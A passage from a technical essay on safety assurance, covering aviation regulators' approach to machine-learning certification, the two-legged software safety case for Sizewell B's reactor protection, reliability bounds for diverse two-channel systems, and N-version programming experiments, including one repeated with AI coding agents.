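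- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain, where it is intended, and outside it, where it is not
- expected error, a statistical measure of how wrong the model's predictions are likely to be in use
- level of confidence, a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes
- data completeness, meaning that the modelling data cover the whole range of valid inputs

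A fuel-network supplier could turn each of these into a requirement. For example, it might require that a 1% change in any one reading moves the estimate by no more than 1.5%, and then test the finished network against that limit.

The FAA's position is reasonable, because a team can follow every step of the W carefully and still produce a flawed network, and the flaw can't be traced from the records. Measuring the finished network is more direct. In its presentation, the committee partly answers this by describing the draft's approach as performance-based, since "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". EASA also prefers to rely more on the frozen model than on the training tools, which brings the two sides closer than the labels "process" and "product" suggest.

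But measurement is limited by how many cases can be tested. About 3,000 representative cases without a serious error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a thousand, while showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The FAA's approach is therefore quite practical at level D and gets harder as the required rate falls. The measurements also depend on data completeness, the last item on the FAA's list. Completeness depends largely on how well people have defined the ODD and collected data to match it, so the FAA still has to judge that part of the process.

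EASA's main worry about the draft has been the timetable, because it wants a standard in time to support its own rules. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but that date passed without publication. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and in October 2026 the committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December. Further documents with use cases and supporting information have a target of mid-2027.

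Manufacturers would like the regulators to recognise each other's findings in the meantime. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without an agreed process, applicants will have to repeat much of the work, and that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft. AIA, the US aerospace industry association, also asks for mutual recognition and warns against regulators acting in isolation. Manufacturers have an obvious commercial interest in this, but a second regulator that examined the same data and ODD could add as little as the second laboratory working from the same rig measurements.

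### The first approvals

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought the first might go to a system that warns pilots when they risk running off the end of a runway. A traffic-detection system might come next, with both approvals possible within twelve months. The Swiss company Daedalean has been developing one that finds other aircraft in camera images. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, as saying that an AI-based traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

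These were forecasts, and EASA's later public accounts of its work do not confirm either approval. The September 2026 conference paper lists EASA's recent AI activities as guidance, a proposed rule and research. AVweb's report from the same month describes developers demonstrating cockpit systems at an EASA event but mentions no approved system. Neither source set out to list approved products, so a certificate could have been issued without appearing in either. The approved issue paper for Recommended Cruise Level remains the clearest documented agreement between a regulator and an applicant, and it covers a level D function that a pilot is free to ignore.

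## Nuclear protection software: an argument with two independent legs

Nuclear engineers had to justify software that nobody could prove faultless long before aircraft makers took an interest in machine learning. Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, England, started up in 1995 with software in its emergency shutdown system. People can learn far more by reading such software line by line than by reading the weights of a neural network, but its assessors still did not think it plausible to claim that the program was free of faults. The operator made a more modest claim, supported it with two separate lines of argument, and had a second shutdown system that contained no software.

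### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

The Primary Protection System compares measurements from the plant with set limits. If a measurement goes outside them, the system shuts down ("trips") the reactor and starts any emergency equipment the fault requires. The Secondary Protection System can also trip the reactor, but it uses hardwired logic. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes four redundant channels in each system, which acts only when two of its channels agree. This voting copes well with a broken sensor or circuit but helps little against a programming mistake that all four channels share.

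The primary system's software has about 100,000 lines, according to Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. It is that long partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages the redundant parts. The primary system's probability of failure on demand had to be no worse than 10⁻³, meaning that it should fail, on average, at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to trip.

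A minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British parliament, describes a primary system meant to protect against all faults and a secondary one for the "less unlikely faults". For example, if the primary system fails once in every 1,000 demands and has no backup, a fault that occurs once a year would go unprotected about once in 1,000 years, which is far too often for a reactor. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years would go unprotected about once in 10 million years. Only the common faults need a second system, and because they have one, a claim of 10⁻³ is enough for the software.

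The choice of hardwired logic also mattered. A few years later, a study group of the government's nuclear safety advisory committee reviewed the use of computers in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998). The group did not believe claims of extremely high reliability that depend on two software systems failing independently. It also thought that engineers can demonstrate only quite modest levels of software reliability, and that safety cases should not require more.

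The operator, Nuclear Electric, still had to show that the software reached 10⁻³. In an answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister said that inspectors would not consent to the software's use until the company had made an acceptable safety case. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, report that the case used a two-legged argument. In such an argument, one leg rests on the quality of the development process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished product, for instance by testing and by static analysis, which examines a program without running it.

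*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers one part of that evaluation. Ward cites a paper by two Nuclear Electric engineers on how to show that source code matches the contents of the memory chips. Analysts read the source code, but the reactor depends on what is in the chips, and the translation between them could introduce an error that reading the source code would not reveal.

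### What the regulator asks of each leg

Britain's current nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still uses this approach. Its 2023 guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, calls the two legs "production excellence" and "independent confidence-building".

To show production excellence, the developer must follow current standards from the first specification to the commissioned system, run a modern quality management system and test every function. This leg already includes some independence, because people who did not specify or design the system verify each phase, and people who did not specify, design or manufacture it devise the on-site demonstration.

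For the other leg, a team independent of the suppliers examines the final software completely, preferably using techniques the developers did not use. The team also checks the design and production processes and assesses the test programme. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, in which testers run many realistic demands and count the failures. It allows this testing to support either leg.

Findings from the second leg can weaken the first. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, correcting them isn't enough, because they also cast doubt on the developer's process that let them through. ONR then regards the argument as weaker, even though the software has improved. This is sensible, because a process that missed many faults has probably missed others, and the independent team will not have found them all.

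ONR also limits the reliability that the two legs can support. It considers 10⁻⁴ failures per demand the best figure that current techniques can justify for a single computer-based safety system. It asks for a robust justification of any claim better than about three failures in ten demands. Inspectors should also be wary when a case adds up small reliability claims for several low-integrity computer systems, since the same mistake may affect them all. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems, at least one should not be computer-based. In its assessment of the UK EPR, a later reactor design, ONR asked for a demonstration that the non-computerised system was diverse, and for a justification of the reliability figures both separately and in combination.

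### How much confidence a second leg adds

Regulators were asking for two legs before anyone had a theory of how much the second one added. Bloomfield and Littlewood addressed that question in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), and their 2004 paper gives a simple account of why one leg may not be enough.

Suppose testers run 4,603 realistic demands without a failure. If their assumptions hold, they can be 99% confident that the probability of failure is below 10⁻³, which leaves a doubt of 1%. One assumption is that the tests represent real demands. If the testers are only 99% sure of their assumptions, and we pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever an assumption is, the doubt becomes

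0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02.

More testing can reduce the first term almost to zero but does not change the second. A second leg that rests on different assumptions might reduce that term. Two independent legs that each gave 90% confidence would together give 99%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think such independence is unlikely. They cite physicists, who check each other's work as thoroughly as anyone but overstated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants for more than a century.

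Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a fuller model in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In it, an imaginary expert wants to know whether a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is a set of tests with no failures, and the other is a proof that the program meets its specification. The tests depend on an oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether each result is correct, and the proof depends on the specification. The oracle or the specification may be wrong, and someone who misunderstood what the reactor needs could easily put the same mistake into both.

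The model is a Bayesian network, which calculates how the expert's doubt should change as evidence comes in. The results depend heavily on what the expert believed at the start. Here are three of the examples, with the doubt that remains after each kind of good news:

| The expert's starting beliefs | Tests only | Proof only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle is more likely to be right if the specification is wrong | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
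| Specification and oracle tend to be wrong together | 7.4% | 12% | 6.2% |
| Both are almost certainly right, but if one is wrong the other nearly always is too | 0.04% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

In the first example, the second leg removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, though independent legs would have reduced it to about 1.4%. The starting beliefs are also odd, because the probabilities Littlewood and Wright chose give the oracle a 71% chance of being right when the specification is wrong and only 38% when the specification is right. A shared misunderstanding would produce the opposite pattern. The second example has that more natural pattern, and there the proof adds little to the tests.

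In the third example, a successful proof lowers the expert's confidence from 99.96% with tests alone to 96.7% with tests and proof together. This follows from the expert's beliefs. The expert is almost sure that the specification is right but thinks that hardly any system is free of faults. If the specification is right, the proof will reject practically every system with a fault, so only about one system in a hundred should pass. If the specification is wrong, the model makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every system passes. A pass is therefore much more likely if the specification is wrong, so it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. Since this expert believes that a bad specification nearly always comes with a bad oracle, the 10,006 successful tests also lose much of their value.

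Littlewood and Wright say that some of the starting beliefs behind this result look unrealistic, and they leave open whether experts judging real systems would ever hold beliefs that produce it. They could not find an example of the reverse, in which successful tests lower the confidence that a proof has given, but in one example nearly 20,000 successful tests raised that confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

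The second example probably matters more in practice than the third, because the beliefs it involves are quite ordinary. A second team that takes its specification from the first will add little, however good its tools are. It would do better to work out independently what the system must never do, based on the hazards of the plant.

### When a simple channel may be perfect

An argument leg is an evidence layer and does not change the plant, whereas the secondary system at Sizewell B is a protective layer. Littlewood and Rushby wanted to know how much credit that system deserves. One of them had worked on the difficulties of assessing the plant's protection in the early 1990s.

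The complex system is channel A and the simple one is channel B. Either can make the reactor safe, so the pair fails only if both fail on the same demand. Assessors cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs, because experiments with separately written versions suggest that both tend to fail on the same hard demands. The probability that both fail is the product plus a covariance term for that overlap, which hardly anyone can estimate for a particular pair.

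Littlewood and Rushby avoid it by asking whether B has any faults that matter. If B is simple enough, it may have none, in which case it will never fail however long it runs. They call such a channel perfect and write pB for the probability that B is not perfect. For A they use the ordinary probability of failure on a demand, pA. The argument then takes three steps.

1. If B is perfect, the pair cannot fail. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
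2. An imperfect B might still work on the demand in question, but assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. Then P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once we know pA, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether A will fail this time. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and P(pair fails) ≤ pA × pB.

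With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. The second figure means that assessors are 99% sure B has no dangerous fault, not that B fails once in 100 demands. Supporting that claim for a small piece of logic is much easier than showing by measurement that the whole system fails only once in 100,000 demands.

Perfection here is judged against safety, not a written specification. A proof that B meets its specification is strong evidence, but it does not reduce pB to zero because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for well-analysed channels, but admitted that nobody yet had experience of assessing such a probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

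### Shared doubt about both numbers

The bound assumes that we know pA and pB, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the engineers understood the requirements well, in which case pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. If the engineers did not, pA is 9.1 × 10⁻³ and pB is 9.1 × 10⁻². The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the product is about 8 × 10⁻⁵. This is about eight times the product of the averages, because pA and pB are both high in the same case.

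Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for everything that could defeat both channels at once, such as a mistaken requirement. They assume that the system is then certain to fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

British nuclear guidance recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ on claims about common-cause faults, and they adopt that value for C. The total is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

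The term C soon dominates. If engineers improved both channels until pA and pB were each 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Beyond a certain point, then, money spent on either channel is wasted unless somebody also reduces the doubt about what the channels share. The paper suggests that people may need to be sceptical of much stronger claims, or that C may be too crude because it lumps real common causes together with mere links between beliefs.

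Littlewood and a colleague, Andrey Povyakalo, handled the links another way, without requiring independence: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 10⁸ demands. But the method does not limit how high the failure rate could be in the other 15% of cases, which a regulator would want to know.

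### False alarms and badly chosen alarms

A second channel may act when it should not. An unnecessary trip is usually an expensive nuisance at a power station, but it may be dangerous in an aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat false activation as a separate kind of failure, with its own probability and consequences. They consider a monitor that checks a system in operation and raises an alarm if it detects a breach of a safety property. A monitor with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect greatly reduces the risk from missed failures. But if a false alarm could do serious harm, the chance that the monitor has a fault that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that false alarms would be rare even with such a fault.

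Their example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor checked whether data on one of the aircraft's electronic links were physically plausible, and treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the link had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked exactly as specified. The fault was in the property its designers chose to check, so a perfect version of the monitor would have done the same.

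Designers can also go wrong by trying too hard to avoid false alarms. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, much as the float switch does in the fuel-gauge example. The warning computer ignored that unit unless both of the main fuel computers had failed, and it did not count the faulty one as failed. The backup therefore depended on the state of the system it was backing up. Littlewood and Rushby suppose that the designers did this to prevent false low-fuel warnings.

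The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring the distribution of fuel among the tanks, a property that belongs in the safety case rather than the software requirements. Such a monitor would have revealed the problem much earlier, and a false alarm would only have led the crew to consult a checklist.

### Monitors around learned components

ONR has been examining how AI would affect this way of working since at least 2020. It has since supported trials in a regulatory sandbox, and in September 2024 it published a joint paper with its Canadian and American counterparts. It also commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from the consultancy Adelard, which offers advice to ONR but does not state ONR's position.

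Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component itself, so the justification has to be mainly about the wider system. Operators might show that any output of the component is harmless, that other parts of the system will prevent any harm it could cause, or that the component removes more risk than it adds.

The two-leg approach runs into the same difficulty. A developer could offer EASA's learning assurance as something like production excellence. But the other leg requires a thorough analysis of the finished product, and except for small numerical networks, no tool yet does for a neural network what static analysis did for the code at Sizewell B.

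If other parts of the system are to prevent the harm, something has to notice that the component has gone wrong. Adelard discusses three places to look:

- **The inputs.** An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the operational design domain. This is easy for a temperature and hard for an image, since deciding whether a picture has suitable lighting is itself a vision problem. A monitor that learns what is normal from the training data inherits the gaps in those data.
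- **The internal state.** A health monitor uses signs of uncertainty inside the model, such as a confidence score. Adelard warns against treating such a score as a probability or putting it into a reliability calculation.
- **The outputs.** A behaviour monitor keeps the outputs within limits that engineers know to be safe. Tighter limits are easier to check but give up more of the benefit of using AI.

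Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs. Such monitors also treat an unusual reading as a bad one, the same weakness that showed on Flight 903. Sometimes engineers can change the surroundings instead. For example, they could install lamps and use a light meter, a conventional device, to confirm that the camera has enough light.

Detection is of little use without a response. Adelard doubts that a conventional system can usually take over, because if one could do the job, people would have used it in the first place. It expects most handovers to go to a human operator, who may not notice an output that is wrong but plausible. This seems too pessimistic for a reactor. The secondary system at Sizewell B cannot do everything the primary does, but it only has to detect certain dangers and trip the reactor.

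American regulators appear to be moving in a similar direction. According to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects, in a 2024 assessment, that physics-based models will be used in roles that matter for safety. Grosvenor and colleagues also see nuclear and aviation guidance converging on an independent monitor around each learned component, but they are describing their own company's product, which is built that way.

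### Carrying the argument over to aircraft

A reactor's protection system is rarely called on, and when it is, its one safe action is to shut the reactor down, which is called a trip. (The reactor still needs cooling afterwards, but other equipment provides it.) An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a trip. A monitor can switch off a faulty function, but as Littlewood and Rushby explain, this only turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which some other part of the aircraft must then make up for. Where another part can do so, the nuclear reasoning carries over fairly well. Littlewood and Rushby note that aircraft guidelines already accept a level C system with a level A monitor as one way of meeting level A. However, EASA does not yet allow lower levels inside a machine-learning constituent.

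The arithmetic is harder in the air, because most aircraft functions work continuously and engineers count their failures by the hour. The bound becomes

failure rate ≤ M + F × pB,

where F is the failure rate of the main system, pB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything they share, such as a sensor. Suppose a learned component makes a dangerous error no more than once in 10,000 hours, which would take about 30,000 failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence. With a monitor at pB = 10⁻³, the second term is 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is a thousand times better than the component alone but still a hundred times worse than the target for catastrophic failures. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take about three million hours of testing, or a monitor with pB = 10⁻⁵, which is beyond the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. M would have to be smaller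 still. The British claim limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to each demand and not to each hour, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but nuclear assessors would probably be surprised by how little shared doubt this leaves room for.

The argument suits the fuel gauge because a float switch is simple, measures the danger directly and can use its own wiring, and the crew can take sensible action when the lamp comes on. It suits a network that finds the runway in a camera image much less well. Unless the airport or the aircraft supplies an independent measurement of position, a monitor has to interpret the scene itself, and no one can seriously claim that a program complex enough to do that is perfect. In that case both channels are fallible and their failures may covary, so the product pA × pB no longer applies. To take credit for the monitor, engineers need evidence of how often both channels fail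 on the same image.

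## The 27-version experiment: whether separate designs fail separately

In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming as a defence against the mistakes that identical copies of a program share. Several teams write the same program separately, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together only once in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions do fail independently.

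### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether some of the echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Everyone worked from the same requirements document, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. The students could choose their own algorithms but could not discuss the project with each other.

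Every finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 output values with those of a reference program. Any wrong value counted as a failure. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about twenty years of use.

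Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But they often failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

That makes 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) estimates that independent programs would have produced 127. The programs' individual failure rates imply that three or more should have failed together on fewer than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704.

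The statistical test is simple. If program i fails on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum, over the programs, of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). More than one therefore fails with probability P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n inputs, the number of joint failures K should be close to nP, and the test measures the gap in standard deviations:

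z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Knight and Leveson got 100.51.

### The mistakes that programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and left out the 180-degree case. That omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

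Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to a weak grasp of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to the requirements document. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Programs with apparently unrelated mistakes also sometimes failed on the same inputs, so joint failures did not require a common fault.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three, voting by majority, failed on about 40. That is a 17-fold improvement, but had the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would have made it more than 600-fold. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

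### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis co-invented N-version programming and later helped write the definitions of trust and dependability. He and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics complained that students had written the programs casually and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were only an entrance check, given after the students had done their own testing, and that the programs failed less often than those in the critics' published experiments, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard inputs. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to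 find the faults behind joint failures. A tester who overlooks the same awkward case as the programmer will not write a test for it.

The critics also thought that a six-page specification left too little room for different designs. Knight and Leveson replied that it was short because it left out how to solve the problem. A later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms and intermediate values for comparison, which left less room for the programs to differ.

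Avižienis and Lyu pointed out that the UCLA team had removed 82 faults from its six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair. But counting identical faults does not show how often two programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had measured this. NASA measured it with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. The programmers used methods close to UCLA's, and the group that analysed the results, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

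Joseph made a better objection, about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its programs were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers that a voter could have noticed. They replied that if such cases didn't count, a program could become perfectly reliable by always giving up. That is right for a function an aircraft needs all the time, but less so for one it can do without. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if they disagree for long enough. The crew can land safely without it, and only an error that both programs share would go unnoticed.

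The reply leaves open the possibility that better development methods would make a difference. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications, and that N-version programming could still be useful. They objected to reliability figures calculated by assuming independence without measuring it.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports giving the same specification to AI coding agents. The experiment used five agent systems and 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entrance check, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs.

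The programs tended to fail on the same inputs. At least two failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of these shared failures came from the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle.

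Using different programming languages or agents did little to stop programs from failing together. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures Ron and colleagues could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, voting would have cut the average to less than one.

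### Why separate work is not enough

A year before Knight and Leveson's paper, Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) explained how programs written independently could still fail together. Competent teams might write many different programs for the same task. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the fraction of all these possible programs that fail on it.

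If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so for that one input the failures really are independent. In use, though, nobody knows which input will come next. The overall chance of joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

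People who assume that programs fail independently leave out the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The table shows two hypothetical protective layers that each fail once in 1,000 demands. Each layer handles all the ordinary demands correctly and can fail only on the hard ones.

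| Hard demands | Chance that a layer fails on a hard demand | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | once in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | once in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | once in 10,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | once in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | once in 1,000 |

In every row, each layer fails on average once in 1,000 demands. In the third row, this average is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the chance that both layers fail together is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times the figure for independent layers. In the last row, the second layer adds no protection. Engineers who knew only each layer's average failure rate could not tell which row described their system.

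Adding more versions reduces this problem slowly, if at all. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs, and the target is a majority-vote failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when some inputs are harder than others. If more than half of all possible programs get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the vote less likely to be right on that input.

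### Deliberately different methods

The calculation changes if the two teams find different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each development method its own difficulty function, θA and θB. The chance that both programs fail becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In theory, then, two different methods can produce versions that fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood extended the result from software to redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

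If the two layers in the third row of the table are a camera and a radar, and the same 1% of demands are hard for both, they fail together once in 10,000 demands. If only half of the camera's hard demands are also hard for the radar, they fail together once in 20,000. To reach once in a million, only one in a hundred of the camera's hard demands can also be hard for the radar. It is hard to demonstrate that the layers differ that much, even though some difference is easy to arrange.

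Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify a claim of negative covariance in a real application. They also warned that the second method may be worse than the first, so a team that chose it because it is different could end up with a pair that fails more often than two programs built by the better method. The formula also gives an average over all the programs the two methods might produce, but a regulator has to judge one particular pair.

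### Two networks that look at the same runway

The model applies no matter who or what designs the system. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, θ(x) is the fraction of networks engineers might plausibly have trained that would get image x wrong. A wet runway with the sun low behind it will probably be hard for most of them.

Trained networks can also fail together in ways the students' programs could not. Two suppliers may use the same public collection of images, and if it contains no snow-covered runways, both networks can fail on them. Starting one network from different random weights, or giving it a different architecture, does not add the missing images.

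Shared labels are worse in one respect, because they can hide a joint failure from testing. At some airports the landing area begins partway along the paved strip. If the people who label the images consistently mark the end of the paving instead, both networks will learn to aim too short. If the same people also label the test images, the wrong answer will be scored as correct.

Separate designs can also fail together because they share sensors or requirements. If two networks use the same camera, glare can affect both. Adding a second camera may not fully separate them, because redundant components can share software, communication links, calibration or power, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*. If the requirements don't mention closed runways, which are marked with a large painted cross, both networks can meet the requirements and still guide the aircraft to a closed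 runway.

These causes call for different remedies. New images help with gaps in the data, and a different team of labellers helps with consistent labelling errors. A separate hazard analysis may reveal the missing requirement. A second network with an infrared camera, its own data and its own labellers would probably share fewer failures with the first than one that differed only in architecture, though dense fog could still cause both networks to fail.

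The remaining overlap has to be measured. The 2026 coding experiment suggests that different vendors and models are weak evidence of independence, but its ratio of 429 to 115 does not carry over to vision, because its programs were ordinary code that received exact numbers. They did not have to deal with blurred images or missing training data.

Engineers can measure how often two finished networks fail together directly, by running both on the same images and counting the ones both get wrong. Suppose each gets 100 wrong out of 100,000. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.1, so even three or four would be strong evidence against independence. The third row of the table predicts ten. Confirming a joint rate below one in a million would take about three million images. A test on 100,000 images can therefore expose a bad pair, but it is too small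 to establish that joint failures are as rare as independence predicts.

### What ARP4754 allows for independence

Aircraft engineers can get credit for independence without estimating how often two parts of a design will fail together. Under ARP4754, the industry's guidelines for developing civil aircraft and systems, if two functions or items in a design are sufficiently independent, one or both may have a lower assurance level than the function they serve.

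Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe how this works for a level A function in the 2010 edition, ARP4754A. Under one option, a simple monitor can be at level A while the complex component it watches is at level C, or the main component can be at level A and its backup at level C. Under the other option, two independent members are both at level B. Engineers may take the credit only once. If they have already lowered the level of the whole fuel system because something else protects the aircraft, they cannot lower the network's level again inside it.

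The 27 programs were separate items written by different people, but they were not functionally independent because they all performed one function from one set of requirements. A float switch that detects low fuel directly and a network that estimates the total quantity have different requirements, so a mistake in one set is less likely to affect both.

The rule is stricter than multiplying two failure rates, since two members at level C are not enough for a level A function, however independent they are. One member must be at level A or both at level B, and neither EASA's guidance nor the draft international standard yet covers networks at those levels. Two networks therefore cannot currently perform a level A function by themselves. EASA also does not accept reduced levels inside a machine-learning constituent.

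Manufacturers have also been cautious about software diversity. Airbus used it in the A320's flight controls, but according to Littlewood and colleagues, the certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to catch mistakes in requirements. Separating teams can therefore lead to more requirements mistakes, one of the shared causes of failure it is supposed to protect against.

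### When one member is learned

Fenn and colleagues, from BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA's Ames Research Center, asked whether the credit still holds if the complex component is a neural network. An obvious arrangement is a network at level C with a conventional backup at level A. But the backup pattern relies on the main component to notice its own failure and hand over, and they knew of little evidence that learned components can do this. Adding a separate monitor avoids that problem. If the monitor, the switch and the backup are all at level A, current practice sets three conditions:

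1. The network must reach at least level C, and the design must not have used the credit already.
2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think that engineers could in principle meet the third condition by isolating the two parts, but they doubt that the first two conditions are feasible. In 2023 there was no agreed way to show that a network had reached level C, though the draft international standard is meant to provide one. The second condition looks harder, because many monitors for unfamiliar inputs use machine learning themselves and some dangerous inputs look familiar.

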